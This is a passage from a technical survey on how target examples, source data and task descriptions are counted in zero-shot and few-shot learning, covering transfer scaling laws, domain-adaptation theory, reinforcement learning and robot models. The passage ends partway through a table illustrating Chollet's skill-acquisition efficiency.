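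The value of a labelled example also depends on which images the classifier has to handle. Radford and colleagues found that training a final layer on all of ImageNet's labelled images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on seven other collections that share classes with ImageNet. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which was built in nearly the same way as ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches. Zero-shot CLIP was also more robust to such changes in the images than a classifier trained on 16 images per class that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The class names were therefore probably worth more than 16 images per class for recognising sketches.

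### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how many fewer target examples a language model needs if it is pre-trained. They trained models of widely different sizes on varying amounts of Python code, the target, starting from scratch, after pre-training on English text, or after pre-training on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of unseen Python.

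They define the effective data transferred, *D_T*, as the extra Python, in characters, that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. It corresponds to the last column of the kettle table. When target data are scarce, a simple formula fits it well:

*D_T* = *k* × (*D_F*)^α × *N*^β

*D_F* is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, *N* is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and *k*, α and β are fitted constants.

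| Pre-training data | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million weights, pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a saving of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off the measured curves for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, the saving rises only to about 215 million characters, and the ratio falls to 72.

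The exponent α describes how the number of target examples saved by pre-training grows with the size of the fine-tuning set. If α were 0, pre-training would save a fixed number of examples, and if it were 1, pre-training would multiply the fine-tuning set by a fixed factor. The value of 0.18 is much closer to the first case. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that the source and target are closer together, which fits the lower value for models whose pre-training included other programming languages.

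Pre-training also saves more target data when the model is larger. Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger raises *D_T* about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python data. When data is limited, pre-trained models keep improving as they grow, while models trained from scratch stop improving.

Hernandez and colleagues extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, using one character of Python to represent the zero-shot case. Pre-training on text would be worth about 370 million characters of Python, and a prompt with 300 characters of Python would multiply that by 2.8. This would help explain why a few examples improved GPT-3's scores so much. They call the estimate speculative because it goes far beyond the model sizes and data they tested and treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

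The pre-training text may also have contained some Python. For the larger models, zero-shot performance matched training from scratch on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text. To test whether Python already in the text explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had already contained that much, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from English. The experiment doesn't quite rule out hidden Python, because each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of ordinary Python training, and at that rate a trace of less than 0.1% could have produced the whole zero-shot effect.

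With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. The small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data at which training from scratch had nearly stopped improving. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pre-training leaves the weights in a bad starting position. Better tuning might have fixed it, but they did not investigate this, and large models may behave differently. All their results come from one target, Python.

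### Measurements since 2024

In later studies, source data help most when target data are scarce, but the results differ on how this benefit changes with *n* and model size.

Some studies find that the benefit of pre-training fades quickly as target examples are added. *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (2026) tests 20 methods of estimating how many changes turn one graph (a set of points joined by lines) into another. Pre-training on other collections cut the error by a median of 42.9% with 100 labelled target pairs, 14.4% with 500 and 6.2% with 2,000. It helped between 17 and 19 of the 20 methods at each size.

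Pre-training kept helping at larger numbers of target examples in a study of forces between atoms, where the source and target differ only in the quality of the labels. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) pre-trains a model on 174,000 structures labelled by a fast, approximate calculation, then fine-tunes it on labels from a slower, accurate one. Pre-training cut the error by 92% with 1,000 accurate labels and by 70% with 100,000.

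In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (2026), the gain did not shrink over the range tested. The model learned from unlabelled recordings made inside people's skulls and was tested on two people whose recordings were not in the pre-training data. A simple classifier trained on the model's features with about 164 labelled trials matched one trained on the unprocessed features with 3,500 trials, about 21 times as many.

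*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that implies a constant saving of this kind:

loss = (*G* + *A* × *p*^(−*a*)) × *f*^(−*b*) + *E*

Here *p* is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, *f* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting the loss with pre-training equal to the loss without it shows that pre-training multiplies *f* by [(*G* + *A*)/(*G* + *A* × *p*^(−*a*))]^(1/*b*), a factor that doesn't depend on *f*. This corresponds to α = 1 in Hernandez and colleagues' formula. The two formulas therefore predict very different results from labelling ten times as many examples.

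The effect of model size is also in dispute. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies Hernandez and colleagues' measure to heart recordings. On all six tasks, fine-tuning a pre-trained model needed less data than training from scratch, but smaller models saved more data. The exponent for model size was negative each time, compared with +0.38 for Python. The larger pre-trained models weren't necessarily less accurate, because *D_T* compares each model with one of the same size trained from scratch.

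More source data may not help when target labels are few. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) varied the source data from 100,000 to 100 million simulated particle jets. When labels for the target task were plentiful, more pre-training data improved the results. With only 10,000 labels, most versions hardly improved, and the choice of pre-training task mattered more than the amount of data. The model was very small, which may have limited how much it could learn.

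In computer vision, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that pre-training data affect target performance most, followed by model size, and that fine-tuning data matter much less. This ranking compares proportional increases, and a tenfold increase may mean labelling 9,000 more photographs for fine-tuning but collecting billions more for pre-training.

Other researchers instead measure how many source examples it takes to match one target example. *InternData-A1* (2025) reports that for simple robot tasks, such as wiping a stain, 200 simulated attempts were as useful for training as 200 real ones. For harder tasks, such as flipping a package, it took about 1,600 simulated attempts to match 200 real ones. One real attempt was therefore worth between one and eight simulated ones, depending on the task.

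Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) find in *Nothing from Something* that pre-training on text roughly halves the number of examples a small model needs to learn arithmetic with the number zero.

### When source data stop helping: Ben-David and colleagues

Learning theory offers reasons for these differences. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied almost exactly the shop's problem. They trained programs to sort Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware into positive and negative, and tested them on reviews of clothing. Their best-known result limits how badly a classifier *h* can do on the target:

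ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(*h*) and ε_S(*h*) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source.
- *d*(S, T) is a distance between the two kinds of input. For any two classifiers that the learner could choose, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest such difference.
- λ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total of source and target error that any single available classifier can achieve.

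A further term allows for estimating the distance from a limited number of unlabelled inputs, and shrinks as that number grows.

Suppose the camera program is wrong on 8% of camera reviews. Suppose also that one pair of classifiers disagrees on 5% of camera reviews and 15% of kettle reviews, and that this 10-point difference is the largest for any pair. If some classifier is wrong on 2% of each kind of review, λ is 4%, and the program's error on kettle reviews is at most 8 + 10 + 4 = 22%.

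The shop can estimate the distance without any labelled kettle reviews by training a program to tell camera reviews from kettle reviews. If the program struggles, the two sets of reviews are close. The shop can't estimate λ this way, because λ depends on how people label kettle reviews. If "sharp" and many other words change meaning between the two sets, no classifier will do well on both, and λ will be large.

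Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to mix source and target examples. Their learner minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two sets, and their bound gives the best weight. It also gives a point beyond which the source data should get no weight at all, which is when the number of labelled target examples reaches

*V* / *A*²

*V* is the VC dimension of the set of available classifiers. It measures how flexible the set is, as the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. *A* combines λ, the sampling error and half the distance. With *V* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130 target reviews. Above that threshold, using source reviews would make the bound worse, however many there were. Halving *A* would raise the threshold fourfold.

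This explains the crossing in the kettle table. Target examples reduce the error towards its lowest possible value, but source examples leave a remaining error that depends on how different the domains are. The threshold compares two upper bounds on the error, so the real curves could cross elsewhere. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone made the bound too large to be useful as a number. Its shape was more informative, because the mixing weight that minimised the bound also gave low error in the experiments.

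### Converting source examples: the transfer exponent

A distance between source and target can also make transfer look harder than it is. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) give an example where each input is a number, spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the source and between 0 and 1 in the target, and the right answer is "yes" above ½. The distance is large enough that a bound like Ben-David and colleagues' can't guarantee an error below 25%. But half the source examples fall within the target's range, where they are just as useful as target examples, so enough source data can bring the error close to zero.

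Hanneke and Kpotufe instead measure how well success on the source carries over. Let *E_P*(*h*) be a classifier's excess error on the source, meaning how much worse it is than the best available classifier there, and let *E_Q*(*h*) be the same for the target. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant *C* and every available classifier *h*,

*C* × *E_P*(*h*) ≥ *E_Q*(*h*)^ρ

Transfer is easier when the exponent ρ is smaller. With *C* = 1, a classifier whose error is within 1 percentage point of the best on the source is also within 1 point of the best on the target if ρ is 1, but could be 10 points off if ρ is 2.

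They then prove how small the excess target error can be, given *n_P* source examples and *n_Q* target examples. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

min{ (*V*/*n_P*)^(1/((2 − β_P)ρ)), (*V*/*n_Q*)^(1/(2 − β_Q)) }

*V* is again the VC dimension. β_P and β_Q describe the noise in the source and target labels, from 0 in the hardest case to 1 in the easiest. The left-hand and right-hand terms are what source data alone and target data alone can achieve, respectively. No method can guarantee a result more than a constant factor better than the smaller term across all problems with these values of ρ and β.

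The formula also converts source examples into target examples. Leaving out *V*, the source data are worth about

*n_P*^((2 − β_Q)/((2 − β_P)ρ))

target examples. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, this is simply *n_P*^(1/ρ), the form that *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives. For a million source examples:

| Transfer exponent ρ | Equivalent target examples | Source examples per target example |
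|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |

When ρ = 2, the number of source examples that one target example is worth rises with the amount of data. Matching 2,000 target examples takes four million source examples, or 2,000 for each. InternData-A1's ratios of one and eight therefore may not apply to larger numbers of attempts.

In this theory, source data act as a fixed number of extra target examples added to *n_Q*. The graph results above fit this quite well. If error falls with the square root of the number of examples, the 42.9% reduction at 100 pairs is equivalent to about 210 extra pairs, and the smaller reductions at 500 and 2,000 pairs are equivalent to about 180 and 270. A fixed addition of around 200 pairs would explain why the benefit fades, though the square root is an assumption and the reductions are medians over many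 methods. The brain recordings don't fit, since the benefit should have faded there too.

Transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. If camera reviewers are nearly always delighted or furious, their reviews will show little about where to draw the line between mildly favourable and mildly unfavourable. Camera reviews would then transfer poorly to kettles, while kettle reviews with plenty of borderline cases would transfer well to cameras. The exponent can be below 1, which means that a source example is worth more than a target example. This can happen when the source has more borderline cases or cleaner labels, as when laboratory data is used to train a system for noisy real-world conditions.

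The proof that source data alone can reach a low target error assumes that the best classifier for the source is also the best for the target. If it isn't, the source classifier's excess error on the target is the lowest that source data alone can reach, like the adapted program's 15% in the kettle table.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider a learner that pays for its examples. It buys source and target examples in batches, spending about the same on each and doubling the budget every round, and stops when either set is good enough to guarantee the desired error. Given plenty of unlabelled target inputs, it spends close to the minimum without knowing how well the source transfers. The procedure is theoretical, but the shop could similarly label kettle reviews in small batches rather than deciding in advance how many it needs.

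#### When a few target examples are worth far more

A fixed exponent doesn't capture cases where source and target data complement each other. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) describes two classifiers that do equally well on the source, though one relies on the background colour of the photographs, so no amount of source data can distinguish them. A few target examples can rule out the one that does badly on the target, and the large source set can then refine what remains. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's digit problem is similar.

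They call this "strong transfer", in which combining the data beats using either set alone. In "weak transfer", the best guarantee is

min{ε_Q, δ(ε_P)}

where ε_Q is the excess error achievable with target data alone, ε_P is the excess source error achievable with source data alone, and δ(ε_P) is the worst target error among classifiers that do that well on the source. Many older measures of distance, including Ben-David and colleagues', only put upper limits on δ, so they can't detect strong transfer. Linear regression with the usual squared error always falls in the weak regime.

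Fine-tuning meets the weak-transfer guarantee if the source and target share a best predictor. If they don't, it can do worse than training on the target examples alone, which is called negative transfer. Pooling all the examples can also miss the guarantee, as can using held-out target data to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained predictor.

### Learning features from the source: Du and colleagues

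Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse a different kind of help, in which the source tasks teach the learner which features to use. This is closer to how Chen and colleagues' few-shot baseline works. The learner trains on *T* source tasks with *n₁* examples each. Every input has *d* measurements, but all the tasks depend on the same *k* combinations of them, where *k* is much smaller than *d*. The learner estimates those combinations from the source tasks, then uses *n₂* target examples to fit only *k* weights. Its excess error on the target is at most about

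σ² × [ *kd* log(κ*n₁*)/(*c* *n₁T*) + (*k* + log(1/δ))/*n₂* ]

- σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers.
- *c* measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which target inputs vary. A larger *c* means better coverage.
- κ measures how unevenly the source inputs vary, as the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

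Without source tasks, the learner has to fit all *d* weights, and the error is about σ²*d*/*n₂*. Suppose *d* = 1,000, *k* = 10, and there are 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the source term is 0.01, and the equivalent number of examples changes as follows.

| Target examples *n₂* | Source term | Target term *k*/*n₂* | Total | Examples needed from scratch | Ratio |
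|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9,100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 91,000 | 9 |

When target examples are scarce, good features multiply their value by nearly *d*/*k*, which is 100 here. As target examples accumulate, errors in the learned features dominate, and further examples add little. This would explain the falling ratio that Hernandez and colleagues found and, if the features were good enough, the steady 21-fold saving on brain recordings.

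The bound also improves with every source example. Earlier theory treated the tasks as random draws from a larger population, so its guarantee improved only with more tasks, not with more examples of each. Du and colleagues instead assumed that the source tasks are diverse, meaning that together they depend on all *k* features. If every source task ignored a feature, the learner could not discover it and would do worse on a target task that relied on it.

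### Where the theory doesn't fit large models

Ben-David and colleagues, and Hanneke and Kpotufe, assume that the source examples have the same kind of labels as the target. This holds for camera and kettle reviews, but not for a language model trained to predict the next word. Such a model has no source error rate for sorting reviews, so neither formula can be applied. Du and colleagues allow the source tasks to differ from the target, but every task must be a weighted sum of the same features.

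The first two theories also need a VC dimension that is small compared with the number of examples. A large network can fit thousands of arbitrary labels, so with a few target examples *V*/*n_Q* is far above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The network can also find some difference between almost any two domains, which pushes Ben-David and colleagues' distance towards its maximum of 2. Their error bound includes half this distance, so at the maximum it allows an error of 100%.

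Du and colleagues' main bound requires *n₂* to be well above *k*, so it does not apply to most few-shot tests. The image features in Xian and colleagues' comparison had 2,048 numbers each, so the bound would need more than 2,048 labelled examples. Du and colleagues' second version, which they extend to networks with one hidden layer, allows representations with many features if only a few directions matter much. But this version keeps the learned features fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) looks for properties of a pre-trained model that guarantee it will need fewer target examples as its source data grow.

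None of the three theories includes a task description. They can bound the camera program's error when the shop runs it unchanged on kettles, but they can't bound the starting point of CLIP's curve, because that point depends on the class names. Palatucci and colleagues' bound covers descriptions, but only at *n* = 0, and Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the value of a description applies to a simple linear task.

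## Counting shots for agents and robots

The learners described so far receive their target examples from someone else. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to gather its own by opening cupboards, and what it learns depends on which ones it opens. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives rewards and improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has observed.

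In reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues use "K-shot" to mean that the agent learns from K episodes it plays in the new task with its own policy, and the rewards it collects in them. K is less informative here than in image classification. Five labelled photographs are the same for every learner, but if two agents each get one episode in a maze, one may find the exit while the other walks in circles. The total number of episodes also depends on the method. Each of MAML's gradient steps needs new episodes because the policy has changed since the old ones were collected, so an agent that takes three steps on 20 episodes each uses 60.

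### Training contexts and test contexts

A zero-shot claim about an agent also has to state how the test differs from training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a family of environments indexed by a context, *c*. The context stays fixed during an episode. It can set the starting position, the physics, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. The researcher chooses a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test, and scores a policy π by

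J(π) = the average of R(π, *c*) over the contexts *c* in C_test

where R(π, *c*) is the total reward the policy can expect in one episode. The test is zero-shot because the agent trains only in C_train.

In Procgen, a set of simple video games, the context is the number from which a program generates a level. Agents usually train for 25 million steps on 200 levels and are then tested on new draws from the full range of levels. The number doesn't show how one level differs from another, so a Procgen score cannot separate different kinds of generalisation.

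Kirk and colleagues give an example of an environment with two adjustable settings, friction and gravity. During training, one setting varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. The last column, added here, gives the distance a pushed block slides divided by the distance it slides when both settings are 1. This ratio equals 1/(friction × gravity), and it stays between 1 and 2 throughout training.

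| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | Sliding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | new draw from the training range | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | new combination of familiar values | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | new combination of familiar values | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | extrapolation | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | extrapolation | 0.6 |

Kirk and colleagues call the middle kind "combinatorial interpolation". Ordinary interpolation would mean testing at friction 0.75 after training only on values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1. They expect standard methods to fail at extrapolation, since nothing in training shows a policy how to act when values fall outside the training range.

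The sliding distances show that these labels depend on what one measures. With friction and gravity both at 0.5, each value is familiar from training, but the block slides twice as far as it ever did there, which is extrapolation for an agent that has to push blocks to a mark.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, found a similar effect in world models, which predict what an agent will observe after each action. They trained two kinds of agent in one room of a simulated grid for 100,000 steps, froze the weights, and measured the prediction errors elsewhere. In the cleanest test, they moved the whole room 26 cells along the grid and left its walls and rules unchanged. The errors grew for the agent that observed its coordinates, because the new coordinates were outside the range it had seen in training. The errors stayed much more stable for the agent that observed its distance from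 the nearest obstacle in each direction, since its observations were almost the same as before.

Mesbah and Wu are interested in agents that face a series of changing environments. After each change, the agent should reuse what it has learned, adapt it, or learn something new, which roughly corresponds to needing zero, few or many shots. Their experiments cover only reuse, the easiest case. They also caution that distances are an optimistic choice because they suit exactly the changes tested, whereas real observations would mix stable and unstable information.

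The contextual view also explains domain randomisation, a common way of preparing robots in simulation. Engineers vary friction, lighting and other settings widely during training so that real-world conditions are more likely to fall within the training range, where the robot has to interpolate rather than extrapolate.

### Learning during the test

Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to have a memory, so it can adapt during the test episode and still count as zero-shot. An agent might push a block gently, see how far it slides and adjust its next push. It has then learned from the target without being given an example. Whether this should count as zero-shot is also a question for interactive puzzle tests, in which the player has to find out the rules by acting.

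Few-shot meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to do this well, using many practice tasks as MAML does. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective for a trial of H episodes in one task as

average over tasks of [ G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H) ]

Here G(i) is the reward collected in episode i, with later rewards counting for less. The first K episodes are for exploration and do not affect the score. Beck and colleagues call K the "shot".

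In one example, the goal is at an unknown point on a circle around the agent's starting position. An agent trained on many such tasks can learn to walk around the circle until it finds the goal, then go straight there in later episodes. A standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn a single goal. If K is 1, the search doesn't lower the agent's score, so the agent can take risks. If K is 0, every step of the search lowers its score, and a good agent has to balance searching against earning rewards.

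"Zero-shot" is ambiguous for agents that can adapt during a test. RL², a standard method, uses a network that keeps its memory between episodes, so it can adapt after every step. Its objective counts reward from the first episode (K = 0), but Beck and colleagues class it as few-shot because it adapts over a handful of episodes. If the test stopped after the first episode, the same agent would meet Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot. Reporting each episode's score separately would avoid the problem, since the first score reflects training plus any adaptation during that episode, and later scores show the effect of more practice.

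Rewards received during the test are another form of target data. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) train a policy that receives only its past actions and rewards. Because it doesn't see its surroundings, it can move to an environment that looks completely different, which they call zero-shot. The policy worked with new colours, with 3D rendering instead of 2D, and in a simulated robot navigation task. But it needs rewards while it acts, which a simulator can provide but which are usually unavailable in a customer's kitchen.

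### A new reward in a familiar environment

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" usually refers more narrowly to handling a new reward in the same environment. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines it in two phases. The agent first learns from recorded movements without any rewards. In the test, it receives a reward function and must produce a good policy without further learning or planning.

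Many methods rely on successor features. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describes state s. A policy's successor features ψ are the expected future totals of φ, with later states counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, *r*(s) = φ(s)·*w*, then the policy's value is ψ·*w*. Predicting where a policy leads is the hard part, and it doesn't depend on the reward.

Suppose a stockroom robot has two features, whether it is at the loading bay and whether it is in the customers' aisle, and has learned two policies. Policy A has expected feature totals of (6, 1) and policy B has (3, 0). If the reward is 1 for each moment at the bay, the weights are (1, 0), so A is worth 6, B is worth 3, and the robot uses A. If the shop adds a penalty of 4 for each moment in the aisle, the weights become (1, −4). A is now worth 6 − 4 = 2 and B is still worth 3, so the robot switches to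 B without any practice. Practical methods train a policy for every possible set of weights instead of choosing between two.

The robot still has to learn the weights. If the shop gives it the reward as a formula, it can calculate them. Otherwise it fits them by linear regression, using some states labelled with their rewards. Here two labelled states would be enough, one at the bay and one in the aisle. Touati and colleagues call the method "truly zero-shot" when it receives a formula, but "few-shot, zero-planning" when it receives labelled states. Later work uses "zero-shot" less strictly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows up to 10,000 labelled states, and *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) tests different numbers of labelled states but calls the method zero-shot throughout.

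It is also a problem if the features cannot express the reward. If the shop wanted the robot to stay near a window, no weighting of the bay and the aisle would describe that, however many labelled states the shop supplied. Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations, which learn the features and the predictions together, with ten ways of choosing features. With good training data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of an ordinary agent trained on the same recordings with the rewards attached.

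In these tests, the agent already knows the environment well. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* trains on a million steps in each domain of one of its benchmarks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) pre-trains on exploratory data from four simulated domains, then tests 16 tasks in those domains. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the context sets only the reward, which was not the case for any of the 55 test environments in their survey. A high score in zero-shot reinforcement learning is therefore no evidence that the agent would cope with new physics or a new building.

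Researchers also disagree about how much computing the agent may do after it receives the reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, rule out fine-tuning and planning because both can produce behaviour that pre-training had not stored. They propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", under which the computation needed to find the policy does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. Searching through the stored policies for the best one fails that standard, though many researchers accept it as zero-shot.

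### New objects, rooms, tasks and bodies

Claims about robots need another distinction, because at least four things can be new. The table uses examples from work on DreamZero, a robot control model that Ye, Ge and colleagues built at NVIDIA and described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026).

| What is new | Example | What the robot data already include |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a black shirt in a different size | folding a red shirt |
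| Room | a test site in another part of the world | the same task in other rooms |
| Task | folding socks | folding shirts and shorts |
| Body | a different two-armed robot | the first robot's movements |

Ye and colleagues define a task as a motion together with a type of object, so the task with the black shirt is "seen" and the one with the socks is "unseen". Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, define zero-shot generalisation more loosely, as success in any situation that the training data did not cover. Under their definition, a familiar task in an unfamiliar kitchen counts as zero-shot, as does almost every use of a robot outside its laboratory.

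DreamZero starts from a model with 14 billion weights that was trained on web-scale footage to generate video. Given an instruction and the camera's view, it predicts the next moments of video and the movements that go with them, whereas most earlier robot models of this kind turn images and instructions directly into movements. It learned to do this from about 500 hours of recordings in which people steered a two-armed robot through everyday jobs in 22 places, including homes and supermarkets.

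In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested the model in new rooms with new objects. On ten familiar tasks, it reached 62.2% average progress, compared with 27.4% for the best competing model. On ten tasks missing from its robot recordings, such as ironing, untying shoelaces and pulling a cart, it reached 39.5%. Competing models pre-trained on thousands of hours of data from several robots, and then trained on the same 500 hours, reached 16.3%, while those whose only robot data was the 500 hours stayed below 1%.

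The pre-trained rivals' earlier data may have included some of the ten tasks, which would favour them in the comparison. But the tasks were probably not new to DreamZero either. Its video model's training data very likely included people ironing shirts and untying shoelaces, though without any record of a robot's movements. DreamZero's score therefore shows that it can use a robot's arms to do tasks that people probably performed in its training videos, but is weak evidence about tasks absent from both the video and the robot data. The size of the video model also mattered. In a smaller experiment on easy familiar tasks, a version built on a video model with 5 billion weights made 21% progress, compared with 50% for the 14-billion-weight version.

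### Progress and success

Task progress gives credit for partial completion. If folding a shirt takes five stages and the robot finishes three, it scores 60% for progress, but the shirt is not folded. Ye and colleagues' tests on a second robot, a single Franka arm, clearly show the gap between progress and full success. They trained a separate version of DreamZero on a public dataset of recordings from that arm, then tested it twice on each of 20 tasks whose verbs were missing from the dataset.

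| Model | Average progress | Full success | Successful attempts out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% | 9 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% | 5 |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% | 3 |

If a completed task scores 100%, DreamZero's 31 failed attempts still averaged about 34% progress. Among its rivals, π0.5 made slightly more progress than GR00T N1.6 but finished fewer tasks. DreamZero succeeded nine times and its best rival five, a difference of little more than one standard error, so the Franka results alone are weak evidence that DreamZero completes more new tasks.

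Progress scores can also give credit for the wrong behaviour. Ye and colleagues noticed that the competing pre-trained models often reached for an object and tried to grip it regardless of the instruction, which earned partial credit on tasks that begin with picking something up. DreamZero usually failed by generating a video of the wrong action and then carrying it out. When asked to open an oven, for example, it picked up some bread first and got stuck at the oven door with its gripper full.

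### Minutes of practice, videos and failed attempts

Robot researchers often count target data in minutes. To move DreamZero to a new two-armed robot called YAM, Ye and colleagues trained it on 30 minutes of recordings, which they call "few-shot embodiment adaptation". The data contained 55 recordings of 11 tasks, or about 54,000 commands at the 30 commands a second they use for two-armed robots. "Few-shot" is reasonable if a shot is a recording, but not if it is a command. They also say that the adapted model kept its zero-shot generalisation, since it could handle pumpkins and teddy bears that were not in the 30 minutes, so the same test is few-shot for the robot and zero-shot for the objects.

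Videos without recorded movements complicate the count further. Ye and colleagues recorded eight demonstrations of each of nine of the ten unseen tasks, performed either by people or by the YAM robot. They added the videos to DreamZero's training without any record of the movements. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of human video and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of robot video. These gains are about 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors, so they are promising but uncertain. Ye and colleagues still call the tasks "unseen", but the model trained on the videos has had eight examples of each, without the movements.

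*Zero-WAM* (2026) instead puts the video in the model's input. The robot follows a recording of a person doing the new task, with no change to the model's weights, and the paper calls this "zero-shot cross-task generalization". It is one-shot by the convention for language-model prompts, because the video is a worked example of the target task.

Failed attempts can also be useful target data. *World Action Planner* (2026) took a world model trained on a limited amount of simulated data and trained it further on a real robot's ten unsuccessful attempts at new tasks. The system then used the model's predictions to choose its actions, and succeeded in 70% of attempts at one task and 60% at another. It had ten episodes of experience but no successful demonstrations, so calling it "zero-shot" or "ten-shot" without naming the unit would mislead.

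The researchers compared the system with policies that received no target data and with the same policies fine-tuned on the ten failures. The second comparison equalises the amount of data but not its usefulness, because a world model can learn how cans fall from seeing one dropped, while a policy that learns by copying mostly learns to repeat the mistake.

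## Tests in which the target is known to be new

DreamZero's training videos probably showed people ironing, so its score on ironing is weak evidence about tasks that are new in every respect. Most zero-shot scores for large models raise the same doubt, because outsiders can't inspect the source data. Some researchers make sure the target is new by inventing puzzles and keeping them secret, removing a concept from the training data, or training a model only on data they can describe in full.

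### Skill that developers can buy

The best-known argument for such tests is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that a high score on a fixed task shows little, because developers can reach whatever level of skill they like by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. Neither has to make the program better at anything else.

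Suppose a program stores millions of positions from a video game with a good move for each, and handles a new position by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master almost any video game. But how far a new position can differ from the stored ones before the program plays badly depends on its rule for similarity, which doesn't improve as more positions are stored. Chollet gives OpenAI Five as a real example. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

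Chollet also distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, in which a system handles situations it has not met, from "developer-aware" generalisation, in which its developer had not met them either. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution into a program, the program can answer a puzzle it never trained on, but the engineer did the generalising. Tuning prompts and settings on the target raises the same problem, since knowledge of the target then enters through the researchers' choices.

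### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

to a system's score, which is an average over a stated range of tasks. *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* is the system's prior knowledge and *E* is its experience. All three are measured against the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

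- *P* is the share of that program's information that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *E* is the information about the solution that arrives during training, as a multiple of the program's length. Each piece counts only if it is relevant and still new to the system, so a slow learner that needs repetition builds up more experience than a fast one.
- *GD* is the share still missing when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples.

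In the invented example below, three systems reach the same skill on the same task.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner with little prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
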